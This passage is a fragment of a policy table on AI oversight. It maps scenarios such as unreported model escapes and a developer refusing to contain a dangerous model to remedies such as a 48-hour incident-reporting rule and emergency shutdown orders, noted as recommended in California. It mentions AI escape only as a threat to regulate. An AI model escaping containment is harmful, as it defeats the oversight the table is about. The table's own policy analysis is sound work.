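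| Developers don't have to report most escapes | A wider definition of an incident and a 48-hour deadline | Neither directly, but provides evidence for both | Recommended in California; a federal draft also has a wider definition |
| A developer refuses to contain a dangerous model | An emergency shutdown order | Neither; limits the harm after a failure | Recommended in California |
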